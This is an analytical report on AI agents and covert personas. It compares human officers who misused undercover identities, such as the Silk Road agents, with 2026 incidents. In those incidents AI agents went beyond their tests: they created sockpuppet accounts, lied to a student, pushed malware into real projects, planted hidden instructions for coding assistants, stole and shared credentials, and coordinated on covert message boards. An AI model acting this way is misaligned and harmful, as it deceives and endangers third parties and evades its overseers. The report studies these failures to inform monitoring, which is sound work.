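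It is less clear who held the logins. A language model produces text, so another program presumably turned Claude's decisions into clicks and acted as a credential broker. If such a program carries out every instruction it receives, hiding the password from the model gives little protection.

This operation came to light because the model's supplier noticed it. Anyone who uses a commercial model over the internet sends their instructions through the supplier's systems, where the supplier may detect misuse that a social media platform would miss. Suppliers continue to find such cases, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If a military unit ran a model on its own computers, as some of the planned American systems might, no outside supplier would see its instructions.

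### Where principals may have lost sight of personas

Control of the accounts is least clear after a mission ends. The Philippines campaign ended in mid-2021, but X removed the campaign's roughly 300 accounts only after Reuters asked about them for its 2024 investigation. It is hard to tell whether the military kept the passwords secure, lost them, or left the accounts online on purpose because deleting 300 profiles at once would attract attention. In any of these cases, anyone with working logins could still have used the profiles. An AI agent with access to an old credential store could revive a forgotten persona instead of creating a shadow persona.

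Removal by one platform also leaves a persona's accounts on other platforms in place. When Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published their study, the Central Asia group had lost its accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram but still had active accounts on Telegram and two Russian networks. To end the operation, its managers would have needed a list of its accounts on every platform.

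Records of personas' past activity may also have been incomplete. One Twitter account in the 2022 data posed as a private individual in Iraq, although it had earlier claimed to operate on behalf of the US military. Somebody may have reused an old official account without checking its past. They would have seen the conflict in an inventory of each account's earlier missions.

Four accounts in the Iran group are harder to interpret. Most of the group criticised the Iranian government, but these four praised General Qasem Soleimani and attacked Iranian politicians as too moderate. They were active in the same period as the other accounts and used similar methods, but did not post the anti-American material expected from Iranian nationalists. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory call their purpose unclear. The operators may have wanted to gain the trust of hardliners or make them look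 extreme. An operator may also have drifted from the mission, though there is no evidence of this. An outsider could not tell which explanation is right without seeing the operators' orders.

A commander who sees only contractors' reports may also miss an extra account or a message the contractors weren't assigned to post. The platform may then know more about the accounts than the commander does. X could link more than 150 accounts to Tampa from its own data, whether or not the command's inventory listed them.

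### Which operations get caught

These cases are probably unrepresentative of persona operations, because badly hidden ones are more likely to be exposed. The American accounts posted in the first second of the minute and logged in from Tampa. Meliorator's developers used two email domains for 968 accounts and gave every persona the same browser label. An operation with irregular posting times, separate network exits and ordinary email accounts would have been much harder to find.

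Some exposures resulted from disclosures rather than technical mistakes. A tip from an unnamed US agency started the Meliorator investigation, and former officials described the Philippines accounts to reporters. Insiders are more likely to talk about an operation they consider wrong, so insider disclosures over-represent controversial campaigns.

The selection also limits what exposed accounts can show about success. The average tweet in the 2022 data received 0.49 likes, only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers, and one of the Meliorator accounts cited in the affidavit had 23 followers. These figures are weak evidence that covert personas rarely work, because a persona that people trust attracts fewer complaints and may never appear in a takedown.

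The bias probably hides the behaviour most relevant to who controlled the accounts. Platforms detect accounts mainly by what they publish and how they connect, then group similar accounts into one network. A persona that an operator briefly used outside its tasking could be included in that network without anyone noticing the difference. If an agent used a persona only to open a mailbox, rent a server or read a closed forum, it might publish nothing, and a social media takedown would be unlikely to reveal it.

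## Human officers who misused covert identities and funds

Criminal investigators can uncover misuse that a social media takedown would miss, because they can seize computers and demand bank records. In 2014 and 2015 they investigated two American agents who had worked on the case against Silk Road, an online drug market. One, Carl Force of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), ran an authorised persona and, according to investigators, two others that his superiors did not know about, which were the human equivalent of shadow personas.

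The fullest account is *Affidavit of Special Agent Tigran Gambaryan in Support of Criminal Complaint* (Gambaryan, 2015), written by a tax investigator. The affidavit contains allegations, but Force later pleaded guilty and admitted most of the conduct described here.

### Force's three personas

Silk Road ran on Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses, and accepted only bitcoin. Its owner, Ross Ulbricht, called himself Dread Pirate Roberts. Starting in 2012, Force wrote to him as "Nob", a drug smuggler with criminal contacts around the world. Force's superiors and the prosecutor knew about the Nob persona, and Force mentioned it in his official reports.

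Force invented a corrupt contact for Nob, a Justice Department employee named "Kevin" who sold secrets about the investigation. The reports included this cover story too. On 4 August 2013 Ulbricht paid Nob 525 bitcoin, worth about $50,000, for Kevin's information. The money belonged to the government because Force had received it in his official role. But Force wrote in his report on the deal, dated 1 August, that Ulbricht had made no payment, and he never corrected it. In September he moved all 525 bitcoin into his own account at a currency exchange. He also kept most of an earlier payment of 400 bitcoin. When the prosecutor asked where those earlier bitcoin were, Force said they were "at the DEA".

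Later in August 2013 Force contacted Ulbricht as "French Maid". He signed the first message "Carl", then four hours later sent another apologising and introducing himself as Carla Sophia. He offered to sell Ulbricht a name that the head of a bitcoin exchange had supposedly given investigators, and Ulbricht paid 770 bitcoin, about $98,000. According to the Department of Justice, Force admitted that his colleagues did not know about this persona.

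The affidavit also attributes the persona "Death From Above" to Force. In April 2013 its user posed as a soldier seeking revenge for a missing Silk Road employee and demanded $250,000 to keep Ulbricht's identity secret. As proof, the user sent Ulbricht the name, birth date and address of a man investigators had considered a suspect. The man was not Ulbricht, so Ulbricht ignored the threat. The Department of Justice's *Former Silk Road Task Force Agent Sentenced To 78 Months In Prison* mentions several unofficial personas but names only French Maid, so the evidence on Death From Above comes from the affidavit.

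### What was missing from the case file

Force, posing as Nob, told Ulbricht to use PGP, a program that encrypts messages so that only the holder of a private key can read them. A real smuggler might well have done the same, so this helped Force's cover. But only Force had Nob's key and password. The prosecutor repeatedly asked him for readable copies of every message but received fewer over time. When Ulbricht mentioned the 525 bitcoin in an unencrypted message, Force replied as Nob under the subject line "use PGP!"

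In 2014 Force also stole from a customer of CoinMKT, a currency exchange where he was an investor and the de facto compliance officer. He ordered the company to hand over the customer's balances as a federal seizure. The $37,000 in cash went to the government, and Force copied colleagues into his e-mails about it, but he kept the digital currency, worth about $297,000. He filled in a seizure form for the digital currency but asked the DEA's forfeiture specialist not to enter the form in the tracking system. Gambaryan adds that many of Force's superiors were unfamiliar with digital currency, so a report that listed the coins without their dollar value was unlikely to alarm them.

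| Conduct | What the case file contained | Records that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 525 bitcoin paid to Nob | A report that Ulbricht had not paid, with no payment address or decryption key | An unencrypted message on the Silk Road server, bitcoin's public ledger, exchange records |
| French Maid | Reports that described only Nob | Ulbricht's notes on his laptop, server messages, the ledger, exchange records |
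| Death From Above | No mention in the written reports, but a clip in the screen recordings | Server messages, which investigators could match to the clip |
| CoinMKT seizure | A form for the cash only | The company's e-mails, exchange and bank records |

The screen recordings came from Force's official laptop and ran for several hours. One clip shows someone typing a message from the Death From Above account. The DEA's own files therefore contained evidence of an unauthorised persona, but apparently nobody had compared the recordings with the reports.

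### How outsiders caught him

The FBI had copied the Silk Road server for a separate investigation in New York, which Force did not control, and it also seized Ulbricht's laptop. Bitcoin's ledger, the *block chain*, is a public list of every transaction but identifies the parties only by strings of characters. Investigators needed the exchanges' customer records to connect a payment to Force. He had tried to register with the exchange Bitstamp using his undercover identity papers, but Bitstamp rejected them, so he opened the account in his own name.

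Nob and French Maid also used the same outdated version of the same encryption software, with the same default settings. This was weaker evidence than the payments, but it helped link the two personas.

Companies reported Force before investigators had made these connections. When the payment service Venmo froze his personal account, he sent it an official subpoena, apparently using his supervisor's signature stamp without permission, and Venmo told his superiors. The exchange Bitstamp had earlier accepted a scan of his badge in answer to its questions, but it became suspicious because he logged in through Tor. Force explained that he didn't want the National Security Agency looking over his shoulder. Bitstamp reported him to the authorities on 1 May 2014, and prosecutors opened an investigation at about the same time.

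Even so, Bitstamp released a further $201,000 to Force after speaking to another federal agent, Shaun Bridges. A judge later sentenced Force to 78 months in prison and ordered him to pay $340,000 in restitution.

### How Bridges used a suspect's login

Bridges was a Secret Service agent and the computer forensics expert on the same task force. He had also stolen from Silk Road, at first without creating a new persona. On 17 January 2013 the task force arrested a customer-support worker for the site, whom the court papers call C.G. Eight days later C.G. showed the agents how to reset other users' passwords and gave them his login. That same day Bridges used the login to take about 20,000 bitcoin, then worth around $350,000.

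Ulbricht's records pointed to C.G.'s account. He cancelled its access and asked Nob to have C.G. killed, so the task force faked C.G.'s death. Bridges then wrote to Ulbricht as "Number13", claiming to be another victim of the theft who wanted his money back. According to the Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2015), the other agents and prosecutors also blamed C.G. They did not believe his denials and refused to recommend a lighter sentence for his cooperation. C.G. stayed at home in fear until Ulbricht's arrest that October.

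Gambaryan connected Number13 to Bridges partly through one of Force's own reports, which recorded a transfer of 60 bitcoin into a DEA-controlled account. The Silk Road server listed Number13 as the sender, and Force had e-mailed Bridges on the day of the transfer to ask him to top up the account. The report looked ordinary until someone compared it with data from outside the task force.

Bridges moved about $820,000 from a Japanese exchange to a shell company in nine transfers, each below $100,000. He also used his official position to check whether anyone had filed a suspicious-activity report on him. He received 71 months in prison, and the Department of Justice later announced another 24 months for a similar theft. SecurityWeek's *More Prison Time for Ex-Secret Service Agent Who Stole Bitcoins* reports that the second time he stole digital currency from the government.

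### Yellow Fruit's cover business

The US Army had a comparable problem in the 1980s with a secret unit nicknamed Yellow Fruit. Its job was to make sure other special operations units kept their work secret, according to Time's *The Secret Army*. In 1983 the unit set up a cover company in Virginia, Business Security International. Lieutenant Colonel Dale Duncan ran both the unit and the company.

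That year two of the unit's officers complained that Duncan was using false receipts to hide nearly $90,000 in missing money. The officer who first looked into the complaint concluded that the two could not prove it, and the case went further only after a rival unit sent them to more senior officials. The Army disbanded Yellow Fruit that December, and a court-martial convicted Duncan in 1986. Time reports that he was sentenced to seven years, while the New York Times article *Pentagon Linking Secret Army Unit to Contra Money* (Gerth, 1987) reports ten.

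The need to protect the cover apparently made a normal audit difficult. LittleSis' *William Golden* quotes a federal appeals case about a check of the company's books that Duncan himself had requested. Golden, the office manager, obtained Duncan's credit card records without a court order, partly because asking for one might have exposed the cover. The page is a weak source because it seems to combine two men with the same name.

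The unit also had a Swiss bank account. Gerth reports that the Pentagon had no record of it and learned of it from a CBS News report in 1987, more than three years after the unit had closed. According to CBS, someone had withdrawn $2.5 million in one day in 1985 and spent $75,000 of it on a ship that carried arms to Nicaraguan rebels, when US officials were barred from giving them military aid. It was unclear whether any of the money came from the government. Golden, who had raised the alarm about Duncan's expenses, told investigators that he was a signatory to the account. An unnamed source told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that some of the allegations, apparently Golden's, had been withdrawn. The evidence that records were missing is stronger than the evidence about what the money was for. After two years of investigation, the Army still could not account for all of the unit's funds.

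### How secrecy covered the misconduct

All three men had permission to deceive outsiders, which made their misconduct hard to distinguish from their work. Tor logins and encrypted messages to criminals would be warning signs in most government offices, but they were routine on the Silk Road task force. Even selling police secrets fitted Nob's approved cover story, so Force's superiors could have read a message about such a sale without suspecting anything. To detect the misconduct, they needed to know whether the money had reached the government.

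The people whom that information might incriminate largely controlled it. Force wrote the reports and held the only decryption keys. Yellow Fruit was responsible for checking that other units kept their secrets. Some superiors may also have preferred weak records. In a related case in 1985, an Army judge said that the Army had chosen an unusual way of handling money "specifically, to cut off the ability to find the money". He then acquitted the sergeant accused of misspending it.

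Force and Bridges probably expected bitcoin to be harder to trace than it was. Its ledger recorded every payment, and the exchanges supplied the names. However, three convictions cannot show how common such misuse is.

### How far the comparison with an AI agent holds

According to HeraldNet's *Secret Service agent sentenced in online currency theft*, the judge thought that Bridges acted purely out of greed. An AI agent has no personal finances, so its motive would be different, but it could still create an unauthorized persona to finish a job.

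Officers who steal for personal gain are also easier to catch, because the money shows up in their own finances. Force earned about $150,000 a year but deposited some $776,000 from bitcoin sales in just over two years, and to spend the money he had to go through companies that checked his identity. An AI agent could spend a persona's funds directly on servers. Checks on personal wealth would not detect this, so auditors would have to match each purchase to a tasking.

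Warnings from outside would also be less reliable. Venmo could contact the DEA because Force had used his real name and told the company whom he worked for, but a firm hosting a persona does not know of any employer to contact. Colleagues can also give warnings, as in Yellow Fruit, but a team made up only of agents might not do so unless the organisation gave them a way to report one another and tested whether they used it.

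An AI agent could run far more personas at once than Force's three. It might be less likely to sign a message with the wrong name, but personas that share a model and a browser setup could share a technical signature, much as Nob and French Maid did.

The organisation's clearest advantage over Force's superiors is in logging. On its own systems, it can hold the encryption keys and record each message before the agent encrypts it. Software can then compare every recording with the inventory, which nobody seems to have done with Force's recordings. This requires separate credentials for each agent and person, because a site's records would otherwise identify only the shared account, as they did with C.G.'s account.

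Someone outside the unit needs to hold the records of AI agents as well as those of people. An officer who controls both an AI agent and its logs could use the agent for private business and blame a malfunction, much as Bridges stole and let C.G. take the blame.

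## The July 2026 UK test in which an AI agent created false identities

In July 2026 an AI agent ran personas without its principals' knowledge, much as Force had done with French Maid. The agent was taking a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, and used Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work. Over 34.5 hours, without being instructed to deceive anyone, it opened accounts under invented names, used one to vouch for another, and tried to persuade the owner of a real software project to accept malicious code.

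The agent started with much less than a military agent with a persona pool would have. AISI gave it a virtual machine and an internet connection, but no identities, mailboxes or rented servers. It made its shadow personas itself and used them on GitHub, where people can open accounts for free.

### How AISI set up the test

AISI measures how well AI models can attack computer networks. It tests them on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to break into to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test* that each agent worked in a virtual machine stocked with hacking tools and could run commands without a person's approval.

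AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Customers cannot buy the models in this configuration. No agent broke out of its virtual machine, and according to AISI none tried to.

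The main limit on the agents was their prompt, the written instructions for the task. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that the prompt listed which networks were in and out of scope. It did not specify how the agents could use the public internet, and it did not forbid *social engineering*, manipulating people to get into a system. No software checked the agents' actions before they took effect.

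In some runs the prompt was also wrong. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that agents on the harder range, DL-v2, received the prompt for the other range, DL-v1, which put their first intended target out of bounds. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, cites Anthropic's view that this made the challenge very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules.

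### How the agent chose the wrong target

The agent in the longest and most serious run had this faulty prompt. After its permitted attempts failed, it noticed that a machine in the simulated network contacted GitHub, where developers publish and discuss code. It searched GitHub for names from the range's fictional setting and found a real project whose name contained one of them. It then followed activity around the project to a second developer, whose e-mail domain matched an entry in the range's network records.

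Both matches were coincidences, and neither developer had any connection to AISI. The agent nevertheless planned a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker corrupts software that the real target will later install. It intended to get malicious code into the project, wait for a machine in the range to download the update, and take control of that machine. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that every step of this reasoning was mistaken, although the agent carried out the plan competently. If the attack had succeeded, it would have harmed the project's developers and users.

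### The invented people

The agent studied both developers before it approached them. It confirmed that one of their e-mail addresses worked and used the record of past code changes to estimate when its target would be online. It then tried to open GitHub accounts through the anonymity network Tor. GitHub's check for automated sign-ups stopped it, but the check did not appear when the agent switched to another Tor relay.

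The agent's first persona, "miraholt31", offered a bug fix to a network-scanning program called myNetwork. The fix was genuine, but the agent had hidden malicious code behind it. Miraholt31 had almost no history, but on a site where volunteers often send corrections to strangers' projects, a working fix probably gave it some of the credibility that a life story provides elsewhere.

The agent also reported a supposed fault in another project, myPhotos, and hid instructions in the report that only AI coding assistants were likely to read. The instructions were to download and run a script. According to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, the agent signed one fault report in Danish because the project's maintainer spoke Danish.

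It then used an ordinary file-transfer service to send the developers five deliveries under invented names. Two contained malicious code, and three tried to persuade the maintainer to accept and release the bug fix. According to SC Media, the agent also aimed to steal GitHub credentials so that it could approve the change itself. AISI could not determine whether the recipients opened the files.

### The sockpuppet and the cover-up

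Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the bug fix while looking for projects to contribute to. He told Reuters, in an interview NDTV published as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, that more than 20 employers had turned him down for internships and that he wanted to improve his coding portfolio. He posted a public warning that the change contained hidden malware.

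Miraholt31 denied it. The agent then used a second account, "lbrandt-dev", to pose as a user of the program who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in a description of AISI's timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that it would look independent. Miraholt31 then thanked lbrandt-dev for the "independent verification".

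The sockpuppet nearly fooled Demir, who told Reuters that he started to doubt his own conclusion after both accounts had answered him. He thought he was dealing with a human because "it was clearly lying to me". He confirmed his suspicion by running the code in a container, a sealed-off environment on his computer. Chaos Labs reports that the agent briefly had full control inside the container, where it tried to secure lasting access and watched for GitHub credentials. It found none and did not escape the container.

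Meanwhile the agent was removing evidence. It edited earlier posts, rewrote the recorded history of its code and replaced the malicious part with a new version, claiming that the old one was an accidental leftover from private testing. The last of the three versions would have worked only inside the cyber range, because it relied on an address there, but the earlier two could have infected real users. The agent also considered starting again under a new identity.

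The maintainer closed the proposal after confirming that it contained malware. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the run eventually timed out. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In this case, the vigilant person was a stranger who happened to be looking for something to add to his portfolio.

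### Accounts that passed from one run to another

A different Mythos 5 agent built a much larger presence on GitHub, with 145 code repositories (folders for a project's files), 33 software releases and four organisations. Some of its malicious code ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, a GitHub service that checks the outside software a project uses. These containers are designed to run untrusted code safely, and AISI found no sign that the agent had broken into GitHub's own systems.

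The agent also publicly posted an access token for its GitHub account. Agents in other runs, which AISI had intended to keep separate, found the token and took over the account. They used one of its repositories as a message board to leave each other instructions.

Reports differ on why the token was public. According to Gooding, the agent made it public so that its malicious code could receive commands through GitHub. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the agent leaked it deliberately so that other agents could use the account. Both may be partly right, since AISI describes an agent that publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge. The agent's reason matters because an organisation that hides credentials from its agents would mainly prevent careless exposure rather than deliberate sharing.

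OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also found the token in one run and used the account. According to iTnews, it registered with six companies that provide web addresses or connect private machines to the internet, and got past four tests meant to keep out automated sign-ups. It then put a malicious server online to attack the range's target machine. The attack failed because of how the agent had set up the server. Four Mythos 5 runs independently used similar connection services to expose their attack tools to the internet.

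The shared account therefore became a small persona pool that none of AISI's staff knew about. It also remained after the first agent no longer needed it, like the Philippines accounts that stayed online after the Pentagon's campaign ended. A later agent could start with the accounts and instructions that others had left, without having to pass a sign-up check or invent a person.

GitHub eventually suspended the account, and a Mythos 5 agent appealed the suspension while posing as a human. Since the agent was still running when it appealed, GitHub had almost certainly noticed the abuse before AISI did, but GitHub presumably did not know to contact AISI.

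### How AISI discovered the activity

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It also suspended its staff's access to Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other Anthropic models.

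AISI recorded the agents throughout, but nobody read the records while the tests ran. General network monitoring raised the alarm because Tor traffic was unusual on that network. Such traffic might not be unusual in a unit that runs covert missions. If the agent had used only the other relay, AISI might have learned of the false identities later, perhaps from GitHub or Demir.

The records were far more useful afterwards, when AISI's staff used them to reconstruct which accounts the agents had created and whom they had contacted. Staff screened all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages, with software and then examined the suspicious ones by hand. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake personas for deceptive behaviour and hacking.

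AISI published its findings on 4 August. Demir had believed that he was arguing with a human hacker until the institute got in touch.

### How often agents went beyond the test

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The percentages below follow from its counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
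| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

These rates would be uncertain even if every run had been independent. In that case, at the usual 95% confidence level, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 11% to 35%, and 1 out of 35 with a true rate from below 1% to about 15%.

The runs were not independent, because agents in some of them used an account that another agent had created. An agent that finds a working account and written instructions has a head start, so one early agent may have raised the number of later runs on the list. Sol's only run on the list was one of those that used the exposed token. AISI adds that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

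The models are also difficult to compare. The Hacker News notes that AISI's report does not establish that AISI tested Mythos 5 and Sol under matching conditions. One model may have had more runs on the harder range or with the faulty prompt. A fair comparison would give each model the same challenge and instructions, with no access to anything earlier agents had left online.

AISI's list also includes actions that required no false identity, such as exposing attack tools to the internet, so 21% is not the rate at which Mythos 5 created sockpuppets. The most elaborate deception came from a single run, which shows that an agent can do this but not how often it will.

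### Why the agents went beyond their instructions

AISI thinks the difficulty of the task was part of the cause. It suspects that nearly impossible tasks lead models to try more creative solutions that also break more rules. The two most serious Mythos 5 runs both had the faulty prompt, which supports this. But AISI also found runs in which agents acted this way even though they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the faulty prompt may have made the behaviour worse or more frequent but cannot be the whole cause.

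The lack of an explicit ban on social engineering is a weaker excuse. Chaos Labs notes that people and systems outside the range were formally out of scope. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit their internet use, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably. A human tester would hardly need a rule against sending malware to strangers. Still, an explicit rule might have helped. The agent in the longest run seems to have looked for another route partly because its prompt had ruled out the intended machine. If so, it obeyed a mistaken limit on a simulated machine and then attacked real people who were also out of scope.

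AISI suggests that future prompts could define the scope more clearly and explicitly discourage agents from deceiving real people. That would be simple to add to a hacking test, but a persona mission could not have such a blanket rule, because its personas exist to deceive outsiders. The tasking would have to state which people the agent may deceive, under which identities and for what purpose. The agent would then have to judge whether the people it met fit that description, and the agent in AISI's test got this kind of judgement wrong.

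Willison puts more weight on the set-up. He was surprised that AISI ran the agents without any network restrictions. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents run this way, with the classifiers off, attacked real targets. He is right that the attack on myNetwork could not have happened without internet access. But the whole exercise ran with open access, and AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs, so the set-up did not make the behaviour inevitable. Some of the other agents may have solved the challenge or lacked the skill to attack anyone.

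It is also unclear how much the classifiers would have prevented. They might have blocked the malicious code, but a comment from a satisfied user contains nothing technical that a hacking filter would catch. Willison's argument is worrying for persona missions in particular, because an agent needs internet access to run a persona. A military unit could restrict that access but not remove it.

### Whether the agent treated its targets as real people

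In August, AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. At one point the agent wrote in its reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it still appears to have concluded that the two developers were part of the exercise. The two ideas are consistent, because a test designer could have set up fictional people on a real website.

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. Both used experiments in which Mythos 5 continued the task from an earlier point, so that researchers could change what it had been told and see whether it still attacked. Tech Times UK reports these results:

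- In Anthropic's replays from the middle or later stages of the attack, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in 2% of cases.
- When researchers added evidence that the developers were real people, it stopped in 5% of replays.
- AISI repeatedly edited the summary of the situation to make clear that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. This did not reduce the attack rate.

Mythos 5's mistaken belief that the developers were fictional characters is therefore probably not the only reason it attacked them. If it were, the correction should have stopped the attacks much more often. However, the model may have read the added evidence as part of the fiction, and its reasoning often treated the targets as simulated participants despite signs that they were real.

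The replays also began after the model had spent a long time on the attack, so they test whether it would stop but can't show whether it would have started if it had known the truth from the beginning. They are most relevant to a supervisor who discovers a problem halfway through a mission and tries to correct the agent by sending it a message. On this evidence, the supervisor would do better to cut off the agent's access.

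In separate trials, AISI asked the model about the harm involved. The model sometimes acknowledged that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, yet was still highly likely to go ahead when it continued the task. This suggests that an organisation cannot predict an agent's conduct by asking it beforehand which actions would be wrong. Because the questions and the attacks came from different trials, the results do not establish that the model recognised the harm each time it attacked.

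Researchers suggested that this could be *motivated reasoning*, in which the model reaches conclusions that support what it is already doing. AISI cautions that the reasoning may only have justified the behaviour afterwards, not caused it. This limits how much a supervisor can learn from an agent's reasoning. The reasoning did reveal the plan in the sockpuppet's case, but a sincere-sounding note that the target is part of the exercise could mislead the supervisor too.

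### Reviews after the incident

AISI has begun to search its older tests for similar behaviour, and iTnews reported that it had already scanned about 40,000 transcripts. The institute is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and it will no longer grant internet access by default. It plans to check that each task can be solved by the intended route, which would have caught the faulty prompt.

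Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, attributes the AISI incident and the company's own testing incidents partly to poor operational security. It also names motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as problems with the model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. Constantin adds that newer models also started the GitHub attack far less often in replays. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the 30% rate does not predict the rate in ordinary work, but it is too high to assume that the problem has gone away.

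AISI said in August that it planned to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. No such review appears to be public yet. The detailed analyses so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and the company that built the model.

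## Other incidents in which AI agents gathered accounts and relays

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI set up an unauthorised message board, collected other people's logins and sent traffic through computers outside the company. In July, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents mostly took over accounts whose credentials were already public, so they did not have to invent people, as the agent in the UK test had done to deceive its targets.

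### How the message board began

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that many of the agents logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. The next day other agents found such notes and began to add their own. The shared credential already let them write files that the others could read, so they did not have to hack anything.

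By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on what others had posted on the board. That day, agents that were working on an unrelated task and had internet access by another route found six publicly visible Hugging Face access tokens. They used the tokens to create a repository and then a small relay program that ran on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI has no evidence that this relay played a part in the July attack.

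In late June agents exploited another flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access to Artifactory, and one of them created a permanent user account. After Artifactory crashed on 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tasks and rebuilt the system, which erased the board. By 8 July the agents had a new board, where they wrote messages as folder names. Creating these folders required no login, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so removing the credential did not block the new board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents then coordinated more aggressively than before.

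Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this second board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

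The agents gave themselves names, set up mailboxes and agreed on words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" for managing shared equipment. On 13 July one of them accidentally posted as another and set off an unintended action. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. Insiders in any persona pool likewise need a way to recognise one another when anyone can use any name.

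### Why the agents tried to cheat

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each task identifies a weakness in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and its agents rarely gave up.

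Within hours of setting up the second board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have passed by submitting those flags. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents attacked another company for information that could not have improved their scores.

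OpenAI's first statement described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were more interested in learning how the scoring worked. They had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking access to the scoring system or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

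The last figure matters most for agents that run personas. OpenAI similarly found that some agents stopped considering their own tasks and collected access and credentials because they might be useful to the group. An inspector who asks only whether an account would help with the agent's assigned task could miss this reason for acquiring one.

### Other people's accounts

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked and posted them on the board, where agents in separate tests could use them too. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, all with permission to upload material, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

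Agents also tried to open Hugging Face accounts of their own, but OpenAI told the investigators that it had not seen any of them succeed. Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because their traffic came from an OpenAI server, and at least one agent looked for relays that would pass for home internet connections. A military persona would normally come with a suitable network exit, so its agent would not face this obstacle.

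A stolen account also comes with its user's history. One agent seeking access to a restricted dataset chose the stolen credentials for the account that looked most established, because it expected the dataset's owner to trust that one. The agent could use that history without having to build its own, and the account's user presumably knew nothing about it.

The agents were more cautious about e-mail. One found credentials for a mail account on a computer they had taken over, and it considered writing to a dataset's owner. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the message as social engineering, and the first complied. The second agent apparently did not object to requesting the data through Hugging Face, although an access request from a stolen account also deceives the owner. A unit that had banned its agents from sending unsanctioned e-mail would have stopped the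 message but not the access request.

### Relays and storage

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that the agents used four outside accounts on four services during the attack. They used one as a relay and a place to prepare attacks, and another to store data. They only read material in the other two, which did not contribute to the break-in. OpenAI added that agents had used a few more accounts in other tests.

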